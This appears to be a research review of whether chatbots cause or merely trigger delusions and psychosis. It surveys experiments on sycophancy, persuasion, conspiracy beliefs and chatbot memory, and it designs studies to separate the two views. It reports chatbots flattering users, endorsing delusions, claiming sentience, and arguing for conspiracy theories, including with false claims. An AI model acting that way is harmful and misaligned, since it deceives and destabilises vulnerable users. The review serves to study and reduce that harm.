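If someone guesses that the numbers go up by two and the chatbot then shows them 8, 10, 12, they become more confident in a rule that is too narrow. The example fits the actual rule, so the chatbot misleads them only through its choice of example, as in the Bayesian model. In another group, whose chatbot the researchers had told to be enthusiastic and validating, 11.8% found the rule, so flattery seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples.

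The task took about five minutes, and participants had no personal stake in the answer. Of those who saw random sequences, 16% left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw sequences that fitted their guess. This may have slightly distorted the comparison, but it is very unlikely to explain such a large difference in confidence.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their past. The chatbot either took their side or criticised what they had done. After eight exchanges, people whose chatbot had taken their side rated themselves one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and half a point less willing to make amends, than people whose chatbot had criticised them. The study had no group without a chatbot,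 so some of the difference may have come from criticism making people humbler, and agreement may have changed little.

In a related experiment, 801 people read a reply to an imaginary quarrel, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. Those who believed this trusted the reply more, but a reply that agreed with them swayed their judgement by about the same amount either way. This supports part of the substitution view, because the same words from a friend would apparently have misled them just as much.

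But friends and strangers are less likely to write those words. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the chatbots still took the poster's side 51% of the time. This is a rare direct comparison between chatbots and a forum, but that forum exists to pass judgement. A forum for people who believe in secret messages would presumably be much less critical.

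Agreement also affects political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. People also tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, which would make it harder to correct for the slant.

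The best counter-evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Only some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

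When the researchers made the chatbot even more sycophantic, the two sides converged less but still did not diverge. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the arguments and allowed for the amount of flattery they were used to, much as the warned user does in the Bayesian model. They also note that in the experiments on political attitudes, ordinary chatbots with no instructions to agree or disagree had no effect.

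These results make it unlikely that everyday sycophancy pushes most people towards extreme views. They are much weaker evidence about the disputed cases, because the decisions studied were brief and impersonal, and the chatbot had useful information about many of them. It has no such information for a person who asks whether their dead brother is sending them messages, and that person may return to the question every night for weeks.

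The experiments seem to disagree about whether people like sycophancy. Participants in the studies by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same source again. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and enjoyed it less. Both results could be right if people prefer agreement to criticism but find extra flattery tiresome. Training on approval would then produce agreeable chatbots without making them more sycophantic with each generation. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models and found no upward trend in sycophancy.

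None of these experiments specifically recruited people prone to psychosis. The effects could be larger in such people, who may need less evidence to become certain, or smaller in someone whose belief is already fixed. The experiments do show that agreement can shift the beliefs of people who are not ill, which counts against the idea that agreement only reveals an existing illness.

### The same user with different models

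The choice of model greatly affects the replies a vulnerable person receives, as the experiment with the invented user Lee showed and two other tests confirm. That choice would not matter if the replies had no effect on the course of an illness. For *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) wrote 16 conversations in which an imaginary user moves from loneliness or curiosity to a delusion and then to a dangerous plan. They sent the 12 user messages from each conversation to eight models and had another language model score the replies, from 0 if the model challenged the delusion to 2 if it confirmed or elaborated on it. The scorer also counted how often the model urged the user to seek help, up to six times per conversation.

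| Model | Confirmation of delusions (0 to 2) | Suggestions to seek help (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 3.75 |
| o4-mini | 0.81 | 2.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.26 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 0.69 |

The models did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion and the plan. In about 40% of the conversations, the model never suggested seeking help.

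*DelusionEval* takes the real chatbot conversations of 18 people who had become deluded and replays them to other models. Grok 4.20 behaved in delusional ways in 70% of its replies, for instance by endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. The figure was 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50% for GPT-4o and 16% for GPT-5.4. Newer models were not always better, since the older GPT-4 Turbo had a lower rate (32%) than GPT-4o.

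In the original conversations, most of which were with GPT-4o, 86% of the replies were delusional in this sense. The researchers had picked harmful passages, so new replies were likely to look better. But the replay lacked ChatGPT's stored memories and hidden instructions, so the test may underestimate how often some chatbots give delusional replies in everyday use.

Such large differences make it less plausible that chatbots are interchangeable outlets for the same illness. A person in early mania might hear from one model that they have made a historic discovery and from another that they should sleep and ring a doctor. They might still ignore the good advice, or abandon the cautious model for one that agreed with them. Neither test can show whether this would happen, because the user's messages were fixed in advance, so no reply could calm the user or make them worse.

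## Whether tailored conversation persuades more than other sources

If chatbots are replaceable, a web page, a video or another person should change people's beliefs about as much as a chatbot does. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by randomly assigning people to different persuaders. Most of the trials concern politics or charity, and the chatbots in them had instructions to persuade.

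### Debate champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, and compares AI with stronger human persuaders than the other studies do. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

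The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

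| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Even the best humans moved opinion only about two-thirds as far as the AI did in the same sort of conversation. But when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. It normally sent about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. False claims worked about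 as well as true ones, and participants hardly noticed the difference.

This result complicates both views. A chatbot outperformed human strangers, apparently because it supplied more material. Books and busy forums also supply plenty of material, though they rarely discuss one reader's own idea at length. A friend or an admired leader might have done better than the strangers.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p, while talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7p. A conversation can therefore change what people do as well as what they think, at least when the action costs them no more than £1.

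### Text that cannot answer back

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports three earlier experiments that compared conversation with a written message. Of the 76,977 British adults who took part, some discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and others read a 200-word persuasive message written by one of the models. Conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.9 percentage points (41%) more than reading its message did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52%).

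Those figures imply that a message moved opinion by about seven points and a conversation by about ten, so someone who read the message instead of talking would still have shifted about two-thirds as much. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of getting replies, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and contained much more than 200 words.

There is less evidence on video and search. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* cites political experiments in which talking to an AI advocate changed people's candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. But advertisements are much shorter than the videos people watch for hours. In a 2026 study cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, Luettgau and other researchers found that chatbots increased political knowledge about as effectively as people's own internet searches. This supports the idea that search can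 substitute for chatbots in teaching people facts, though people can learn facts without changing their minds. None of these trials compared chatbots with forums of believers, the alternative that matters most in the disputed cases.

### Conspiracy theories in both directions

Conspiracy beliefs are closer to delusions than opinions on tax policy are, although many people share them and most believers are not ill. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in a conspiracy theory they believed by about 20% on average, and that the effect was still present two months later. This was surprising because many psychologists thought counterevidence could do little to change such beliefs.

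Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment in *Just the Facts*, removing one element at a time to find out why it worked. The believers' average confidence began at about 81 out of 100. A full conversation lowered it by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for a chat about an unrelated subject such as cats and dogs. A single message that addressed the person's stated reasons lowered it by 11.8 points. After adjustment, that was about 79% of the conversation's effect (95% credible interval 58% to 101%).

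Facts mattered much more than the format. In a separate experiment, an AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoning reduced belief by 3.8 points, while the usual version reduced it by 10.9. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference.

The effect did not depend on deference to a machine either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that it also occurred when people thought the AI was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that their chatbots worked even though people knew they were talking to AI. A human expert with the same facts at hand might do just as well, but few people know one for every theory they come across.

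The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against it. The models were allowed to lie except where noted in the table.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
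|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to argue truthfully | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points |

On average, arguments against a theory did not consistently change belief more than arguments for it, although they produced more of the very large changes. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory when instructed to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points.

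Telling GPT-4o to argue truthfully reduced its ability to mislead people by about two-thirds, partly because it sometimes switched to arguing for the other side once it began listing accurate facts. It could still mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention, much like the truthful but selective chatbot in the Bayesian model.

### Data, memory and reply

The evidence differs for the three kinds of personalization: using data about a person, remembering earlier conversations, and replying to what the person has just written, which any chatbot does.

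Personal data makes a chatbot only slightly more persuasive in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participants' initial opinions and their reasons for holding them, and in some cases also their demographic details and political leanings. This increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64).

A smaller study had suggested a much larger effect. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had its opponent's personal details, the odds that the opponent would agree more with its side were 81% higher than in debates between two humans who lacked such details. But that figure combines GPT-4's general skill with any benefit from the personal details. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly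 better with those details than without them. The *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim after the researchers found a calculation error and revised the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07.

Personal data may make more difference to persuasion when the reader can't reply. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, from 2024, found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's personality or politics could influence their attitudes. In a conversation, people can say what matters to them, which may be why already having data on them adds so little.

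Memory has been harder to study because its effects may take months to appear. The best trial so far lasted five days. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. For one group, the chatbot remembered the earlier conversations. For another, it had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, and for a third, it had no personal information. Neither kind of personalization made people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions.

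Participants did feel closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but this happened in all three groups. In an exploratory analysis, the rate at which people revealed personal details also grew faster when their chatbot had a memory. The trial probably tested a more careful chatbot than many people use, because the researchers had noticed the model heightening the emotion in some pilot conversations and instructed it to stop.

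Memory of a user can also make a chatbot more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chats from 38 American students and asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas. Adding a stored profile of the student increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although Llama became more agreeable when it had the full conversations.

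In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), five models answered questions after invented conversations in which a user had expressed a misconception. Models that used a memory system were more sycophantic than models that reread the whole conversation, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the chat. Perhaps the extracted memories keep the user's belief but omit the objections to it.

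*PersistBench* (2026) describes a failure in which a chatbot's answer to a neutral question shifts towards beliefs stored in its memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary sycophancy, in which the chatbot agrees with something the user has just written. The failure could matter for a user who tries to start afresh. Suppose a man told his chatbot in March that his neighbours were sending him signals. In April he might ask why a street light flickers, without mentioning the neighbours, and get an answer that brings them up. A search engine that ignored his history would give him the same page as anyone else. But these tests measured only what the chatbots wrote, not how their answers affected users.

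Conversation persuades more than a fixed message, which suggests that replying to what the person has just written matters more than having their data. But in the conspiracy trial, a single message written to address the person's own reasons achieved most of what a conversation did. An ordinary web page is not tailored in this way.

### Influence that builds up unnoticed

Many people worry that a chatbot could gradually change someone's beliefs through hundreds of remarks too slight to notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Participants spent four weeks getting used to a specially built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others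 used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by one percentage point, which could easily have been chance (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation changed it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). A more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect of the covert argument, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

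One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to raise the policy. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw the policy mentioned. But even for people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. The weekly surveys showed no clear build-up of the effect over time, and people whose conversations offered more chances to raise the policy were no more persuaded. Participants were also slightly more likely to find the covert chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

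This is good evidence against the idea that occasional hints add up to a large change, but much weaker evidence about delusional spirals, in which the user raises the subject and returns to it night after night. The chatbot in the trial also contradicted people, whereas a sycophantic one agrees with them and may be harder to recognise as biased. None of these trials tested the open conversation repeated many times, which would be a closer parallel.

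Whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate depends on how quickly each one fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In their 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

As an invented example, suppose that 40% of any change survives for a month, which means that about 97% survives each day. If a conversation every night added just one point, the total would level off at:

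1 ÷ (1 − 0.97) = about 33 points

If one conversation a month added ten points, the total effect would level off at only about 17 points (10 ÷ 0.6). Frequent small effects could therefore add up to more than a rare large one, even though each fades. The calculation assumes that the hundredth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful because the conspiracy trial suggests that most of the persuasion comes from the first message. However, a user who keeps developing a new theory gives the chatbot new material every night.

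### From a changed opinion to an illness

A person doesn't have to be ill for a chatbot to change their beliefs. The participants came from the general public, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over humans was significant in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological groups. A few unusually suggestible people could not have produced the results, because if only 1% of participants had responded to the AI, each would have had to move about 1,300 points on a 100-point scale to produce an average change of 13 points.

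But changing an opinion is very different from causing a delusion, and the new conspiracy beliefs could be corrected. In the experiment with the unguarded GPT-4o, belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started, after a second conversation corrected the false claims. One participant's confidence that the government controls people with "chemtrails" rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation with ordinary GPT-4o, then fell to 10% after the correction. However, the corrections came within minutes, and the participants had been uncertain to begin with, so these results can't show how easily someone would give up a belief after discussing it with a chatbot for three months.

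Delusions also differ in subject matter. If chatbots persuade mainly through facts, they should have less influence on someone who believes a dead relative is sending messages, since there are no public facts about it. But a chatbot can invent claims or give ordinary details special meaning. The San Francisco woman, for instance, may have seen the list of her brother's online traces as evidence.

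A new belief does not always lead to action. In the experiment with Claude, Gemini and Grok, Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. The three models raised private belief by 16 to 23 points, but none significantly increased people's willingness to post in favour of the theory. Posting online and giving away a few pence are both very different from attempting suicide, and none of these trials measured suicidal thoughts or acts.

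Most of a conversation's effect on opinion disappears within months, which is more reassuring about psychosis than about suicide. A delusion has to last, but in a suicidal crisis, even an effect that would have faded within a week could lead to someone's death.

The conditions also differed from those in the disputed cases. Researchers paid the participants, chose the chatbot and usually set the topic. Ordinary users can leave a chatbot that contradicts them and stay for months with one that agrees, so a short trial could overstate the effect of unwelcome arguments and understate the effect of welcome ones. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* warns against applying any of the political effect sizes to health.

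Like the trial of warmer and colder chatbots, these experiments were also far too small to detect new cases of psychosis.

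## Which studies could tell the two apart

First episodes of psychosis are so rare that a study would have to follow millions of people to find out whether chatbots add any. The required size comes from a standard formula:

n = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the yearly rates of illness in two equal groups, and n is the number of person-years that each group needs. A person-year is one year of one person's life. The 7.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. If the normal rate is 26.6 per 100,000 a year, the international figure used earlier, and chatbots raise it by 10%, then:

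n = 7.84 × (0.0002660 + 0.0002926) ÷ 0.0000266² = about 6.2 million person-years

About 1,650 people would fall ill in one group and 1,810 in the other. The required size depends heavily on the effect:

| Effect to detect | Person-years needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Psychosis up by 3.8% (one extra case per 100,000 a year) | 42.5 million |
| Psychosis up by 10% | 6.2 million |
| Psychosis up by 50% | 295,000 |
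| Psychosis doubled | 88,000 |
| Suicide up by 10%, from 9 per 100,000 a year | 18.3 million |

OpenAI could easily find enough people to detect a 10% rise in psychosis, since two groups of 6.2 million are together about 1.4% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. But the study would need records of both chatbot use and later diagnoses, and neither OpenAI nor the health services have both. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden keep national health registers and have about 28 million inhabitants in total. If 15% of them took part and stayed in their groups for three years, the study would be just large enough. The only realistic way to run it is therefore for a chatbot company to work with several national health services.

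Testing whether chatbots worsen an existing illness is much easier, because relapses are common. If 30% of patients with a psychotic illness relapsed within a year using a cautious chatbot, and 40% did using an agreeable one, a trial would need only about 350 patients in each group to detect the difference. Clinicians' main concern is that chatbots worsen existing illness, and a few large hospitals could test that without waiting for a study of millions.

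### Assigning the chatbot at random

The most direct test would randomly assign people to an agreeable chatbot, a less agreeable one, web search or a human to talk to. If the outcome were a score for early psychotic symptoms instead of a diagnosis, about 1,570 people per group would be enough to detect an average difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

On the substitution view, all four groups should have similar symptoms by the end of the stated period, because people without the agreeable chatbot would meet some other trigger. If chatbots add harm, the agreeable chatbot's users should do worse than the people using web search. If the less agreeable chatbot did no more harm than web search, agreement would be the likely cause of the extra harm. If an equally agreeable human did as much harm as the agreeable chatbot, whether the agreement came from a chatbot or a person would matter less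 than how easily people can find it.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing trial. The researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. The researchers did not measure psychotic symptoms, and the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. A trial of early psychotic symptoms could use the same groups, but it would need to last longer and should record sleep.

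A trial should also vary how agreeable the chatbot is separately from the model, since a newer model may differ in many other ways. Conlon and Schwardmann did this in their experiment on decisions by randomly assigning both the model, GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the instructions that made it more or less sycophantic.

People may not stay with the chatbot they are assigned. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. People assigned to a more cautious chatbot might therefore go back to an agreeable one at home. Akbulut and colleagues checked for this kind of problem in their trial of personalization by adjusting for how often participants said they used AI, and their main results held. Zhao and colleagues used software that blocked 36 AI services and could detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but 19%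 of those who completed the two-week ban broke it at some point.

Such lapses would mean that a study of rare illness has to be much larger. If a fifth of the people in the cautious group effectively went back to an agreeable chatbot, a 10% difference would shrink to about 8%, and each group would need 9.6 million person-years instead of 6.2 million.

A trial could miss a real difference if it lasted only a few weeks or excluded the people most at risk. Finding a difference in early symptoms would still leave some doubt about psychotic disorders, because most people with mild symptoms never develop one.

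### Ethics and stopping rules

Researchers could hardly justify giving a flattering chatbot to someone prone to mania. But they could recruit people who already talk to one for hours a day and randomly offer some of them a more cautious model, so that nobody would face more risk than they had already chosen. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes similar supervised experiments comparing levels of sycophancy and ways of ending a risky conversation. It suggests asking participants after each conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue.

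The trial would need rules for removing participants. For example, a clinician could call anyone who scored above a set symptom threshold, hardly slept for two nights or mentioned suicidal intent, and could then stop their use of the assigned chatbot. The researchers should count each removal as an outcome, or the results would leave out the people harmed most.

An independent committee should also compare the groups on dates fixed in advance and stop the trial if one is clearly doing worse. Repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm, so early checks normally require stronger evidence than the last one. A trial that stops early tends to exaggerate the effect, because it may have stopped when chance had widened the gap between the groups.

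These precautions would change what the trial measures, because even a dangerous chatbot might look fairly safe if clinicians caught every emerging episode. Taking a chatbot away abruptly could also cause distress. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that psychotherapy patients tend to do worse when treatment ends prematurely, so a gradual change of model would probably be safer than a sudden ban.

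### Releases in random order

Chatbot companies already run randomized experiments on their users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests new models on a small number of users before release and looks at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. These tests did not reveal the sycophancy of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because the people who tried it liked it.

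A company could instead release a less agreeable model to a random tenth of its users in January, another tenth in February, and so on, and compare them with the users still waiting. If agreement adds harm, those who received the new model early should have episodes less often than those still waiting. Under the substitution view, the two groups should not differ over the stated period.

The method can compare the two models only until the last group gets the new one. If the old model had only brought forward episodes that would have happened anyway, a difference that appeared in March might have disappeared by the following March. To find out, the company would have to keep a random group on the old model for a year or more, which would be hard to defend if it believed the new one was safer. Most users would also not know they were in a health study, so the company would need outside ethical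 review and some form of consent.

A study should measure its outcome with data from outside the chatbot, because users of the new model who write fewer delusional messages may be healthier or may have taken their theories to another chatbot. OpenAI has the means to look for such messages. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than three million conversations without anybody reading them, and followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode for three months. Such monitoring could provide an early warning, but it couldn't replace hospital records.

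Comparing two versions of a chatbot can show whether a design change would prevent harm, but not whether people would have fewer episodes if chatbots didn't exist.

### Bans, updates and outages

Some changes in chatbot use have already happened for reasons unrelated to any one user's health. If chatbots add harm, episodes should become less common after people lose access to a harmful chatbot and more common after a chatbot becomes more sycophantic. If chatbots are only a substitutable trigger, neither change should affect the total number of episodes for long.

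| Event | Date | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Italy blocks ChatGPT | 31 March 2023, for about four weeks | Users in Italy |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 24 to 29 April 2025 | ChatGPT users generally |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | 25 November 2025, after a period of daily limits | Users under 18 |
| GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | August 2025, soon reversed, then 13 February 2026 | People who still chose GPT-4o |

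Apparently nobody has published an analysis of psychiatric emergencies around any of these dates.

The GPT-4o update has the best-documented dates, but it lasted only a few days, and OpenAI had already changed its hidden instructions late on Sunday 27 April to make it less harmful. If 500 million people were using ChatGPT at the time, about 1,460 of them would have developed a psychotic disorder in any four days. Even if the update raised the risk by half, the 730 extra cases would have been scattered around the world, and many patients would not have seen a psychiatrist for months. Nearly everyone received the update at once, so there was no obvious comparison group.

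*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports from people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them or somebody close to them. Of the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm, most placed it between April and September 2025. This timing fits with the update but doesn't isolate its effect. The updated model was available for less than a week, so it cannot easily explain six months of cases. The number of users was also growing quickly, and ChatGPT gained the ability to remember earlier conversations that April. The support group only began collecting the reports in August 2025, so people may have remembered recent cases better.

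The original release of GPT-4o in May 2024 may be a better starting point. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that posts about emotional support from ChatGPT and attachment to it began to increase on a large Reddit forum shortly afterwards. That suggests people started using the chatbot differently, but not that more of them became ill.

OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day when the company announced the model's final retirement. That is fewer than a million people, so a study that followed all of them for a year could reliably detect a fall in psychosis only if it was about a quarter or more. These users were also unusual, since they had deliberately kept an old model that they found warmer. Some could have kept using it through OpenAI's service for software developers, which the company did not change.

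### A birthday as a dividing line

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would limit users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then reduce the limit until the chat ended for them on 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Unlike the other events, this ban would let researchers compare people just under 18 with people just over 18, who should be similar in most other ways. If the chatbot had been causing additional episodes of psychosis, the younger group should have fewer after the ban than the usual rise in psychosis with age would predict. The substitution view predicts no such difference.

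About 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users were minors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Even if researchers could identify all two million, follow them for a year and find an equally large comparison group, they could reliably detect a change in the rate of psychosis only if it were about a sixth or larger. The comparison around the 18th birthday would use far fewer people, so it would be better suited to common outcomes such as sleep, self-harm and emergency department visits.

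Many teenagers may have kept using the company's chatbot. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes how easily they could sign up with a false age under the company's earlier restrictions. Others presumably moved to ChatGPT or another service, and if they did equally badly there, this would show only that one chatbot can replace another. Patients also often move from child to adult psychiatric services at 18, which can change how doctors record a diagnosis. Researchers could account for this by checking for the same gap in earlier years.

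### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

Economists have studied the Italian block, but for its effect on programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software fell by about half in the first two working days, then returned to normal. More Italians also began using tools that disguise their location. *Beyond Code* (2025) also used the block, comparing Italy with France and Portugal.

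Researchers could apply the same method to psychiatric admissions, but would probably learn little. Italy has about 59 million people, so about 1,200 would normally develop a psychotic disorder in four weeks. If one Italian in 20 used ChatGPT in 2023, about 60 of those patients would have been users. If the block prevented half of these cases, the national total would fall by 30, but chance alone can move a four-week total by about 68 in either direction. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT also lost the beginning of a long conversation, so it may not have posed the same risk as later versions.

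Outages are even shorter, but their timing has little to do with any one user's state of mind. If a chatbot stopped working across a region at midnight, researchers could check whether its users slept longer, which would suggest that it had been keeping them awake, or whether crisis lines received more calls, which would suggest that it had been supporting some of them. An outage of a few hours could affect a suicidal crisis but would probably tell us little about psychosis. Chatbots may fail more often when many people are using them, so researchers should compare the outage with the same hour on other nights or with regions where the service kept working.

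### The distress of losing a chatbot

A ban could seem harmful at first even if it prevented episodes later. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined Reddit posts before and after 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when companies changed or withdrew a chatbot that people used for companionship. They found immediate increases in anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal language. The response was generally worse when the change disrupted the relationship more.

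Part of that result comes from how they chose the events. A change that didn't take the companion away completely made the list only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction. Upset people are also more likely to post, so the typical user may have been less distressed than the typical poster. Still, the distress was real for some. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that several users described Character.AI's ban on minors as "absolute hell".

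A study that looked only at the first two weeks after people lost access to a chatbot could make chatbots look protective, when it was measuring the shock of losing one. A study that began three months later would miss anyone who had died during those two weeks. Researchers should report the results for each period separately and then add them up.

### One person's heavy and light weeks

Another approach compares each person's weeks of heavy chatbot use with their weeks of light use. This controls for every vulnerability that stays constant, such as genes or a difficult childhood, but not for things that change from week to week. For example, a break-up or a week of drug use could lead to both heavier chatbot use and an episode.

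It is also still possible that the illness causes heavy chatbot use, rather than the reverse. The psychiatrist Karthik Sarma describes a patient who takes many showers when becoming manic, although the showers don't cause the mania (University of California, San Francisco [UCSF], 2026). If chatbot use is like the showers, it should increase only after the first signs of illness, such as shorter sleep. If it contributes to the illness, weeks of heavy use should come before those signs. To tell which came first, researchers would need daily records of sleep and symptoms as well as the date of the first hospital visit.

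Mehta and colleagues built a statistical model to study the order of messages, and it could be adapted to study the order of days. They also point out that delusional ideas are fairly common, and that clinically serious ones preoccupy and distress people more and are held more firmly. A weekly questionnaire should measure all of these, since the chatbot might make someone more certain of an idea they already had.

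Episodes would rise after weeks of heavy chatbot use whether the chatbot was a distinct cause or a substitutable trigger. The difference should appear later. As an invented example, suppose that a large group of users would normally have eight episodes a month. After a month of heavy use they have 20, which is 12 more than expected. If the chatbot only brought those 12 forward from the following 11 months, there should be 76 episodes in that period instead of the usual 88. Phillips looked for the same kind of dip after newspaper stories about suicide. But chance alone could move a total of 88 up or down by about 18, so a study would need several times as many people and at least a year of follow-up to detect the dip.

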